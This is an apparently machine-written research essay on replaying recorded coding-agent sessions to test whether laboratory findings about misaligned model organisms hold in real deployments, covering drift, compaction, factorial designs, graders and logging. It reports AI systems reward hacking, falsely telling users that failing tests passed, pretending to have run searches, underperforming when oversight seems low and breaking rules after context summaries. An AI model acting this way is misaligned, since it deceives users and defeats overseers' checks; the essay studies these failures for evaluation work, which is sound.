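# Testing laboratory findings about misaligned AI on replayed histories of real agent deployments

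## What replay is meant to find out

Replay is a method for testing AI agents on records of their past jobs. Engineers restart a recorded job at a chosen point and let a model continue from there, cut off from live systems. They compare the result with the original, or with a run in which they changed something. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one version, which the company uses to forecast how a new model will behave. Replay can also help to check whether misbehaviour that researchers deliberately produced in a laboratory occurs in agents that people use for real work.

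A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop. Suppose one has worked in a company's repository for six weeks. It has saved a few dozen notes about the codebase, and the software that runs it has several times replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary. Since launch, the company has also connected it to an issue tracker and a deployment tool.

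*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a laboratory finding about emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow data makes a model misbehave broadly. The experiment used three such models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered each of 168 prompts from outside its training subject eight times. Between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

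Suppose the company then learns that its agent's model was trained partly on a narrow batch of faulty code. The company can't tell from the laboratory figure whether the finding applies to the agent in the repository. Weeks of ordinary, careful work in the agent's history might suppress the behaviour, or the deployment tool might give it a way to appear that a question-and-answer prompt never did.

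### From a prompt to a history

The three models in that experiment are model organisms, which researchers deliberately train or prompt to have a specific undesired trait so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) proposed the approach as a source of "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) followed with a study of models that misbehave when a trigger appears. The approach is attractive because it gives researchers control over the failures they study. For instance, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses small datasets to induce clear failures on demand, whereas naturally occurring ones would be hard to work with.

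Model organisms differ from the models that people use. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that organisms at the unrealistic end of their range prove only that a behaviour is possible. One reader of the proposal doubted that organisms, at least early ones, give strong evidence about what will happen outside the laboratory. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured a related problem in 80 published organisms, each with a hidden decision rule about matters such as whether to buy a car. The organisms kept 85.7% of their base model's score for conversation quality. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% for naturalness, on a scale where 100% means that a classifier cannot tell it from the base model's. Retraining on the same rules by a different method recovered much of the loss, so some of the oddity came from the training method rather than the trait. Wang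 and colleagues were concerned with tools that inspect a model's internals, but the problem plausibly affects studies of behaviour too.

Replay does not repair a damaged organism. What it can change is the situation in which a model has to act. A laboratory finding of this type is a rate, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* spells out what such a rate depends on besides the model: a distribution of prompts, and an indicator that marks each output as misaligned or not. For an agent one has to add the scaffold, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and context management (many engineers call it a harness). As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the scaffold and the model together. So we can write the rate as

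$$r(M, S, D) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D}\,[\,g(M, S, h)\,]$$

where M is the model, S the scaffold and D the distribution of situations h that the model meets. The function g is the grader, a model or rule that labels an output 1 if it shows the misbehaviour and 0 if it does not. In the laboratory, D is usually a set of prompts that somebody wrote. Replay draws h from recorded work.

Replay starts from a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results, and its reasoning if the developer kept it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, with about 2 million tool calls. A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a chosen point. Replaying the trajectory means generating everything after that point again in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the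 working environment where commands cannot affect real systems. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds some of its test tasks in roughly this way, starting the agent at a later user message and giving it the earlier turns as history.

### How a deployed agent drifts

After six weeks, the agent in the repository differs from the one the company switched on. Deployment drift here means change over time in a deployed agent's model version, scaffold, memory, context, users or surroundings. Treating these changes as one makes the cause of a problem hard to trace, as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found in spring 2026.

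They complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March engineers lowered the default reasoning effort.
- On 26 March they shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn.
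- On 16 April they added an instruction to keep text short, which, together with other prompt edits, hurt the quality of the code.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown nothing wrong with the new instruction. Engineers found a 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Because the three changes reached different users on different schedules, their combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

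The most obvious kind of drift is a change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who upgrades an agent replaces one checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, with another. The scaffold tends to change at the same time. Anthropic retuned Claude Code in the weeks before it released Opus 4.7, partly because the new model wrote more than the old one. A before-and-after comparison of live use would therefore have mixed the effects of the two changes.

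Stored memories can change how an agent behaves even when its weights and instructions stay the same. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents with biased memories to agents with neutral ones, and measures the share of tool settings that each group changes for the worse. Subtracting the neutral group's share from the biased group's share separates the effect of the memories' content from the effect of having memories at all. The biased memories made tool settings worse in every model tested.

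A long context can itself affect how an agent behaves. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). All of them tended to drift further from their assigned goal when the job required adapting over a long period and something in the environment pushed against the goal. Newer agents are steadier but can still drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models in a simulated stock-trading job held to their goal under pressure when they started fresh, but often drifted too when given the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed. A test that always begins with an empty history would miss this inherited drift.

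Compaction replaces older history with a summary when the context fills up. Scaffolds differ in what triggers it. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agents Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI summarise at a set number of tokens, while Cline lets the model ask for a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that could only be met by breaking it. No agent broke the rule with the full history in view, but after one compaction, violations rose to 30% with the same models and requests.

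That striking result came from nine hand-written scenarios with deliberately tight summaries. Real sessions look milder, though not reassuring. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions from *SWE-chat* and found that 81% of the users' constraints survived the next summary. Summaries dropped about 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but more than a third of the instructions about how to work and of the orders to leave something alone. Salle and colleagues counted lost rules but did not measure what the agents did next, so multiplying their figure by Chen's would not give a rate of rule-breaking in real use. In their benchmark runs, on a task that forbade copying an existing program, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so a lost rule cannot explain why they started.

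The remaining kinds of drift come from outside. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's method, lists new third-party tools, new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the things that change what a model is asked to do. The paper reports that misbehaviour rates often varied more within a single deployment of ChatGPT than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) complicated that comparison.

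A replay gives the experimenter a good grip on some of these and a poor grip on others.

| Kind of drift | How a replay holds it fixed | How a replay varies it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Run the original checkpoint, if it is still available | Run a different checkpoint from the same prefix |
| Edited instructions | Keep the recorded system prompt | Add, remove or reword one line |
| New tools | Offer only the tools the agent had at that moment | Add or withdraw a tool, with sandboxed or simulated results |
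| Accumulated memory | Restore the notes as they stood | Delete notes or substitute neutral ones |
| Long context | Keep the prefix exactly as recorded | Shorten it, or swap a summary for the full text |
| Changed mix of users | Sample from one period or group | Reweight the users already on record |
| Changed outside world | Restore the files and web pages of the day, as far as copies exist | Edit those copies by hand |

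Replay can show only as much about users and the outside world as the recordings contain. Reweighting cannot add a kind of user who has not arrived yet, and *SWE-chat* covers only part of the present population because its developers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions. A recording also doesn't contain the message a user would have typed after seeing a different answer. Williams and colleagues therefore treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled.

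### Why better hand-written tests are not enough

A developer could try to avoid all this by writing a more elaborate test with an invented repository, notes and summary. Williams and colleagues name three weaknesses of handmade tests.

One limitation of test suites is that they contain only the situations their makers thought of, and a new model may misbehave in others. For example, an agent that has been running for six weeks may well have forty notes, a third of them out of date, but few test writers would think to include that in a test.

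Another is that the prompts are unrepresentative. Test makers pick hard or adversarial cases because those are likely to bring out failures. This is sensible for finding out whether a failure can happen, but it makes the result unreliable as an estimate of how often it does happen, because the rate was measured on a deliberately skewed D, in the notation above.

The last is recognisability. Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two possible causes, since the task itself may be suspicious or the environment may look fake. To tell them apart, the team at the UK's AI Security Institute took logs of its own staff's Claude Code sessions, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran those tasks again in a simulated environment. This method is useful because the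 tasks are real, but the agent starts each one afresh, without the old notes, summaries and earlier mistakes that a replay from a prefix keeps.

Hand-written tests are still needed to catch rare failures. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will very likely be missing from a sample of one million. OpenAI keeps its adversarial tests for that reason, even though replay gave it better forecasts of the behaviours whose frequency changed most.

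### Three designs

Counterfactual replay runs the same prefix with and without one change to test whether that change affects the agent's behaviour. It is well suited to investigating the gap between Chen's result and that of Salle and colleagues. Researchers could restart a real session just after a summary dropped one of the user's rules, both as recorded and with the rule put back, and compare how often the agent breaks it.

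Checkpoint comparison means running two or more versions of a model from the same prefixes to see whether a candidate model, the version awaiting release, misbehaves more or less often than its predecessor in the recorded situations.

Canary deployment releases the new version to a small, monitored share of users or tasks to test whether the prediction from replay holds once people react to the agent and its tools act on live systems. Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code is a fair argument for this design, since neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the faults at first. Anthropic has since promised trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less capable.

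## Stating a laboratory finding as a claim that replay can test

The claim "Models trained on faulty code also misbehave elsewhere" is too vague for any of these designs to test. It leaves open which model is meant, where "elsewhere" is, what counts as misbehaving, who decides, and how often it has to happen before it matters. Anyone who has already seen the replays can answer those questions in whatever way suits them, so the company with the coding agent should answer them before it runs any replays.

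The model has to be a particular checkpoint in a particular scaffold. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a claim about alignment should state the configuration behind its evidence. In the paper's stress test, one scaffold raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. So the company can't assume that its scaffold affects an organism and a production model the same way.

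"Elsewhere" has to be defined as a population of histories, for example every September session in the repository, restarted at each user message. The choice of population can change the rate a lot, because many moments in real work leave little room to misbehave. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a language model rate how much room each test prompt left for a harmful answer that still made sense. An open question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. After harmful training, models tended to give more misaligned answers to prompts that left more room.

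Coding sessions are full of messages like "run the tests again", which give the model little chance to show the behavior. The company should include them if it wants a rate per message of real work, and exclude them if it wants to know what the model does when it has the chance. Either way, it should rate how much chance each prefix gives the model from the prefix alone, before it sees any output.

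A general "misalignment rate" is too coarse to specify the behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored the trained models on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. They also measured the usual share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions. Among 1,317 pairs of trained models with identical results on the standard questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the standard questions, although their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

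Domingues and colleagues also require emergent misalignment to appear outside the subject of the training data, and they drop test prompts whose subject matches it. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude almost every history of a coding agent whose model was trained on faulty code. A sensible compromise is to apply the rule to the behaviour rather than the setting. More faulty code wouldn't count as emergent misalignment, since the training taught it, but telling the user that failing tests had passed would.

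The grader needs cut-offs as well as instructions. Domingues and colleagues had two judge models from different families score each answer from 0 to 100. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for behaviour and above 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. They then checked whether their ranking of the models held under other cut-offs. They kept refusals of dangerous requests in the denominator, since refusing is good behaviour there, but dropped refusals of factual questions because they leave nothing to check. Anyone testing an agent similarly has to decide whether to count runs that crash or stop to ask the user something.

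Last comes the threshold, the smallest rate or difference that would change what the company does. Written out in full, an invented claim for the repository might read:

> When September's sessions are restarted in the 1 September scaffold, at the first user message after a failed test run, the model trained on faulty code is more likely than its matched control to tell the user that the tests passed. The difference is at least 2 percentage points, as measured by version 3 of the grader.

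Williams and colleagues froze their graders in a similar way before they looked at GPT-5.4's production data.

### Persistence, occurrence and drift

That invented claim is about an organism. The company probably cares more about its released model and whether that model gets worse with age. These need separate claims. O is the organism, C is its matched control, and P is the production model. S is still the scaffold and D the distribution of situations.

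The persistence claim is that the organism keeps its trait in real histories:

$$r(O, S, D_{\text{real}}) - r(C, S, D_{\text{real}}) \ge \delta$$

The occurrence claim is that an ordinary production model shows the trait there:

$$r(P, S, D_{\text{real}}) \ge \tau$$

The drift claim is that ageing makes the trait more or less frequent in some model M, which could be the organism or the production model:

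$$|\,r(M, S, D_{\text{aged}}) - r(M, S, D_{\text{fresh}})\,| \ge \varepsilon$$

The company fixes δ, τ and ε beforehand.

None of these implies another. The organism may keep its trait through months of real work even though the production model never had it, perhaps because the faulty batch was too small a part of its training. The production model may also report failing tests as passing for an unrelated reason, such as training that rewarded it for finishing tasks. The company would then have a real problem, but the laboratory finding wouldn't explain it. Ageing might also change the organism's behaviour but not the production model's.

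The study by Williams and colleagues is evidence about whether a behavior occurs. They ran ordinary GPT-5-series models with no planted trait, so we can't learn from their results whether a planted trait would have survived.

### The factorial design

A factorial design runs every combination of several factors, which lets the experimenter see whether one factor's effect depends on another. Here the factors are the model (organism or matched control), the situation (synthetic prompt or replayed history) and its age (fresh or aged), which makes eight cells. To test occurrence, the experimenter can add the production model as a third model in the replay cells.

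To test the effect of age cleanly in a replay, the experimenter can compare a prefix as recorded with the same prefix without its old notes and summaries. Comparing sessions from week one with sessions from week six is easier, but users may have asked for different things by week six. To age a synthetic prompt, the experimenter can put it at the end of a long invented history.

The matched control is an ordinary model that went through the same training as the organism, on the same prompts, but with good answers in place of bad ones. Domingues and colleagues made one for 12 of their 13 datasets. Comparing the organism with the untouched original model is cheaper, but it can overstate the effect of the bad answers. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), the original model leaked information in 4.6% of runs of a test scenario. After training on synthetic records of harmful tool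 use, it leaked in about 24%, while a version trained on harmless tool use leaked in 15.5%. The increase is about 19 points over the original model but only 8.5 over the harmless version, so more than half of it seems to come from training on synthetic tool use, whether harmful or harmless.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran a small factorial of this type in *Conditional misalignment*, using only synthetic prompts. Their organisms were copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, and their controls were copies trained on secure code. Both answered the eight standard questions, first plainly and then inside a wrapper about preparing materials for a class. The organisms almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, but did so 7.1% of the time with the wrapper. The controls stayed near zero in both conditions. Varying only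 one factor would not have shown that neither the wrapper nor the training was enough by itself. The same training had very little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time with the wrapper.

Now take an invented example with replays, leaving age aside for the moment.

| Share of runs with the misbehaviour (invented) | Synthetic prompts | Replayed histories |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | 30% | 6% |
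| Matched ordinary model | 1% | 0.5% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5.5 points |

The share of the effect that survives the move to real histories is

$$\frac{6 - 0.5}{30 - 1} = \frac{5.5}{29} \approx 0.19$$

or about 19%. Whether that sounds like a little or a lot depends on the scale. In synthetic prompts the organism misbehaves 30 times as often as the ordinary model, and in replays it still does so 12 times as often. Both descriptions are correct, so the company should pick one before it has the numbers. Points are probably better for estimating harm, since they translate into a count of bad sessions.

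Points have their own weakness when the ordinary model already misbehaves often. Domingues and colleagues found base rates for deception between 46% and 70%, which leaves a harmful dataset little room to add more. They divide the rise by the room that was left:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 70% is 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the 40 points left before 100%. In the invented example, the ordinary rates are so low that correcting for this leaves the surviving share at about 19%.

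Accounting for the age of the histories could change the conclusion. The organism's 6% might be an average of 9% in fresh histories and 3% in aged ones, in which case weeks of ordinary work seem to weaken the trait. It might also be an average of 2% in fresh histories and 10% in aged ones, in which case a test on new sessions would badly understate how often the agent shows the trait by its second month.

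The example shows only one of the patterns that could come out.

| Pattern | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organism high in prompts and replays, control low in both | The trait persists in real work | Whether any production model has the trait |
| Organism high in prompts, much lower but still above control in replays | Part of the effect persists | Whether tasks, length, tools or the grader account for the drop |
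| Organism high in prompts, level with control in replays | No detectable persistence | Whether the trait was absent or the pipeline missed it |
| Organism low in prompts, high in replays | The synthetic test missed a cue that real histories contain | Which cue it was |
| Organism and control both higher in replays, by the same amount | Real histories bring out the behaviour in any model, or the grader misreads long runs | Whether the bad training adds anything |
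| Organism changes with age, control does not | Ageing acts on the planted trait | Whether it would act on a trait the model picked up naturally |
| Organism and control change equally with age | Ageing affects behaviour generally, for instance through a lost rule | Whether the trait has any part in it |

A drop in the organism's rate is also weak evidence that the production model is safe, because the production model may lack the organism's trait and may have others.

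### The organism as a positive control

Suppose the company replays 20,000 histories with its production model and the grader flags nothing. That could mean the model behaves well, or that the method misses the behaviour. For example, the sandbox might break before the agent reaches the critical step, or the grader might fail to follow a run of 300 tool calls.

A positive control is a case known to contain the behaviour, which the experimenter runs to check that the method can detect it. An organism can serve as a positive control for the whole pipeline, because it goes through the same sandbox, scaffold and grader as the production model. If the pipeline doesn't detect the organism's known trait in real histories, then finding no sign of that trait in the production model is only weak evidence that it is absent.

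Still, a failed check is ambiguous. If an organism scores no higher than its control in replays, it may have behaved well, or the grader may have missed its misbehaviour. To find out which, the company can append outputs that plainly contain the behaviour to real prefixes and see whether the grader flags them. It can also add the organism's training cue to the replayed histories. If the organism misbehaves only with the cue, the pipeline works and the recorded histories don't trigger the trait.

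*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five model organisms that misbehave only when the system prompt suggests low oversight. One completes roughly the first 25–60% of a list of tasks and then stops, which would be useful to look for in a coding agent. But a replay that restores the company's own system prompt would probably not trigger the misbehavior in any of the five.

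Some organisms never take up the trait they are trained to have. In experiments by Domingues and colleagues, the same training produced an average shift across behaviours of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that their training method reached too little of Qwen's unusual architecture. A replay with such a model would show no sign of the trait simply because the model never learned it, so an organism should show its trait on synthetic prompts before anyone relies on it as a control.

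An imperfect grader also distorts the surviving share. Let s be the share of real cases that the grader catches and f the share of clean outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r)$$

and the measured difference between organism and control is

$$m_O - m_C = (s - f)(r_O - r_C)$$

False alarms that affect both models equally mostly cancel, but missed cases shrink the measured effect. Suppose, in the invented example, that false alarms are negligible and the grader catches 90% of cases in short answers but only 45% in long agent runs. The true effects would then be about 32 points in short answers and 12 in long runs, so 38% of the effect would survive, rather than the measured 19%. People can estimate s by reading a sample of the organism's long runs, then correct for the missed cases.

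Organisms are also likely to be easier to catch than the real thing. One that lies about tests in 6% of sessions is a poor stand-in for a production model that shades the truth once in several thousand. Weaker organisms would help here. Wang and colleagues made some by averaging an organism's weights with those of its original model:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}$$

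They did this to make organisms more natural, but it could also produce a series of organisms with the trait at different strengths, which the company could use to find the weakest trait that a pipeline still detects. The company would have to measure the trait in each version, because its strength doesn't fall in proportion to q, at least in the organism they traced, which had a bias about patients' age. The rate of that bias held steady down to q = 0.8 and fell below their minimum at 0.6.

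Misbehaviour that arose naturally can also serve as a positive control. Williams and colleagues had one case, which they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their audit of replayed conversations would have caught this before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they estimated from replays that the same behaviour occurred in 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Because replay underestimated a known behaviour by a factor of about 21, it could easily miss a rarer one.

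### How results vary with the setting

The invented example has the effect shrinking in real histories. The evidence gives no strong reason to expect that direction.

The most relevant work is a November 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. In a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline, the models learned to reward hack, meaning they got high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks were scored, and they became misaligned more broadly. After safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. Someone who tested these models only with questions and answers would have concluded that they were fixed. In the terms of the factorial, this is an organism that appears aligned on synthetic prompts but misbehaves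 when doing agentic work.

Dubiński and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, and their result closely resembles the situation in the repository. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%. When they added a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

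The company's model was also trained on a mixture that included some faulty code, and its histories contain a lot of Python. Real histories might therefore bring out more misbehaviour than a laboratory test, although the questions in that experiment were unrelated to agent work.

The same issue helps reconcile two findings about repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. With as many as 10,000 harmless examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found that 0.41% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the coding prompt, compared with none of the original model's. Even that small rate would barely have shown up in a test without the coding prompt.

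Askin and colleagues separated topic from task, which most studies mix together. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one of the 12 combinations and tested them on all 12. Misalignment was typically strongest when the test task matched the training task, and changing the topic mattered less.

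The pattern held imperfectly in a follow-up experiment, which trained a second model to imitate the output probabilities of a model misaligned in medical tutoring. The second model gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring prompts and 75% of medical advice prompts, but to 45% of finance tutoring prompts and 26% of sports summary prompts. Within tutoring, changing the topic from medicine to finance lowered the rate by 20 points. Misalignment may carry over from tutoring to advice because both let the model tell the user directly what to do.

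None of the 12 combinations involves editing files or running commands. If the company replays coding sessions with an organism trained on bad medical advice, a fall from 30% to 6% could come entirely from the change of task rather than from the six weeks of notes and summaries. The company can guard against this by using an organism trained on tool use, or synthetic prompts that set the same tasks as the recorded sessions. The second option takes less work, and I expect it to remove most of the ambiguity.

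### How results vary with the recipe

How researchers build a model organism also matters, starting with the bad behaviour they choose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on bad advice became broadly misaligned. Models that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks did not, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The reward-hacking model is probably the better choice for studying a coding agent, and a general misalignment score would have made it look harmless.

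Two organisms can also show the same trait at the same rate but differ internally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small organisms with seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They tuned the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They then tried to detect the quirks with tools that read a model's internals. The tools' success rate varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. They also trained 96 models on the outputs of organisms or of models instructed to show the quirk. One tool identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained organisms and in 16.3% for models that had learned it from those organisms.

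These results concern detection from model internals, in models of about a billion parameters. Nobody knows whether behaviour in long histories varies as much, but it plausibly could, because a trait encoded differently in the weights might respond differently to six weeks of context.

Organisms made only by prompting are particularly poorly suited to replay. In the same study, they showed their quirk in up to 12.5% of unrelated situations, compared with an average of 0.14% for trained organisms. They also depend on an instruction that no real history contains and that a later summary could drop.

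Lost competence can also bias the result in either direction. An organism that can no longer do the agent's job may fail before it can misbehave, and its low rate of misbehaviour would look like a fading trait. Lost ability can also be mistaken for misbehaviour. Ministral-3-14B had the largest shift in the study by Domingues and colleagues, but it also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so they warn that part of its score may reflect that loss.

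Wang and colleagues give some guidance on limiting this. They planted three biases about patients' gender, age and race in a model that answers medical questions. They trained some organisms to imitate biased answers and others on pairs of answers in which the biased one was marked as preferred. For all three biases, among organisms that reliably showed the bias, those trained on pairs kept more of the original model's medical accuracy. Mixing in ordinary chat data, a common remedy for narrow training, made the organisms' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons.

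For the repository, this suggests using at least two organisms that were built differently but have similar rates on synthetic prompts, and reporting how often each completes its tasks. If 19% of the effect remains for one and 60% for the other, the company has learned something about training recipes but not yet much about its histories.

### The missing study

Searches of research preprints found no study that ran a model organism through real production histories, though a developer may have reported such a test elsewhere, such as in the safety documentation for a release.

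Several projects have used real agent records for other purposes. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) took the first user message from each of 50 Claude Code transcripts by safety researchers and had a model try to recreate the rest, to see how realistic the result looked beside the original. These recreations and the UK AI Security Institute's reruns of its staff's tasks all start afresh, so they can't test persistence in aged sessions.

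*EvalDetectBench* (2026) does keep the history. It replays recorded agent sessions, including about a hundred from a public collection of command-line work, to measure whether models can tell tests from real use. The earlier tool calls appear in the conversation, but the replayed model has no tools of its own, so an organism in that setup could say that it was about to delete the logs but couldn't try to delete them.

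## Choosing the histories and protecting the people in them

The hypothetical claim about the repository covered all of September's sessions. Before the company replays any of them, it has to decide which ones to sample, check that its logs contain enough information to restart them, and make sure it is allowed to use them for this purpose.

### Which work to sample

The histories should come from the product whose behaviour the company wants to predict. If the same model also runs a support chatbot, the chatbot's logs may be easier to get, but they contain no deployment tool or accumulated notes. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations in their main study and ran a separate experiment with sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

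A long time window covers more kinds of work and evens out seasonal habits, while a short, recent one is closer to the work the next model will get. Williams and colleagues used long windows for the older models (about seven weeks for GPT-5.2 and three months for GPT-5), and later suspected that recent traffic would have improved their forecasts. For an agent, changes to the scaffold matter at least as much as the age of the sessions, because sessions from before the company connected the deployment tool can't show how the agent uses it. A sensible window starts at the last big change to the scaffold, unless the company wants to study that change.

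Next comes the unit. Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly and ended each prefix at the chosen message. Under this rule a long session counts for more than a short one. Suppose the repository has 90 short sessions with 10 user messages each and 10 long ones with 210 each, and the agent misbehaves after 1% of messages in short sessions and 4% in long ones. The long sessions hold 70% of the messages, so uniform sampling of turns gives

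$$0.3 \times 1\% + 0.7 \times 4\% = 3.1\%$$

Picking a session first and then a message within it gives

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 4\% = 1.3\%$$

The first figure is the share of all messages that lead to misbehaviour, and the second is the average over sessions. A company worried about aged agents should probably use the first, because long sessions barely affect the second.

Neither figure requires replaying a session to its end. Williams and colleagues generated only the next response, and preliminary experiments with more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. An agent can do a lot in a single turn, since a typical agentic trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls. One turn is enough to test whether an agent tells the user that failing tests passed, but testing whether it weakens the test suite a little every day would need whole sessions with a stand-in for the user.

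Uniform sampling wastes effort when the interesting moments are rare. Stratified sampling divides the histories into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and then weights each group's result by its share of real work:

$$\hat r = \sum_k W_k\,\hat r_k$$

Here W is a group's share of all prefixes and r̂ₖ is the rate of misbehaviour measured in that group. Suppose 2% of prefixes involve the deployment tool. The company replays 500 of those and 500 others, and finds 10 cases of misbehaviour in the first group and 1 in the second. Pooling the replays gives a rate of 1.1%. The weighted estimate is 0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.24%, so the pooled estimate is nearly five times the weighted one. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for rare disasters but haven't yet tried it.

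*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) is a useful example because it reports what each filter removed or was meant to remove. The researchers started from a release of *SWE-chat* with 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories. They kept only sessions in which the agent wrote all the code, the scaffold was Claude Code and the user wrote in English. They also removed 50 sessions needed for another test, and any session with a label for known misbehaviour. That left 716 sessions, about 12% of the original. A random sample of 100 would have included roughly 31 from a single repository, so the researchers took one session from each repository in turn, up to four per repository. The final 100 sessions cover 41 repositories.

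This is a good way to get variety, but it can't be used to estimate how often something happens across all 5,851 sessions unless the selected sessions are weighted. The last filter would also be a mistake for a study of drift, because it removes the kind of histories that caused models to drift in *Inherited Goal Drift*.

### What the logs must contain

A transcript is rarely enough to restart an agent. *EvalDetectBench*, for example, used sessions from DataClaw, a tool that people use to publish their own coding-agent histories. Many sessions had no field that identified the scaffold, so the researchers had to infer it and add the tool definitions by hand.

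The company can avoid this if it starts logging the right things early, since it can't recover most of them later.

| What to log | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Reasoning effort and similar settings change behaviour even when the weights don't |
| Scaffold version and the full system prompt | The version alone doesn't capture the company's own instructions |
| Tool schemas (each tool's name, description and arguments) | They determine what the agent could have done at that moment |
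| Memory files, with the time of each edit | The agent may have read a note that it later rewrote |
| Code commit and any uncommitted files | The agent often works on files that nobody has committed yet |
| Context summaries and the text they replaced | Putting a lost rule back requires both |
| Tool results and transcripts of subagents | Later steps depend on them |

Subagents, the helper agents that do part of a main agent's job, are easy to forget. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent.

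Saving every request the scaffold sends to the model is the simplest way to capture much of what the table lists. A request contains the instructions, tool schemas and conversation exactly as the model received them, including any summary. Souly and colleagues rebuilt their staff's sessions from logged requests. The company would still need a snapshot of the files on disk and of any notes the scaffold had not loaded.

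If nobody saved the requests, researchers can use the agent's version number to recover part of them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) ran old releases of five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and captured what each one sent to its model. Some of these releases make additional requests, for instance to get a title for the session, which a sampler shouldn't mistake for the agent's work. A scaffold's default model can also change between releases. The study ran Codex CLI with o4-mini, its default, up to release 0.19.0 and with GPT-5 after that.

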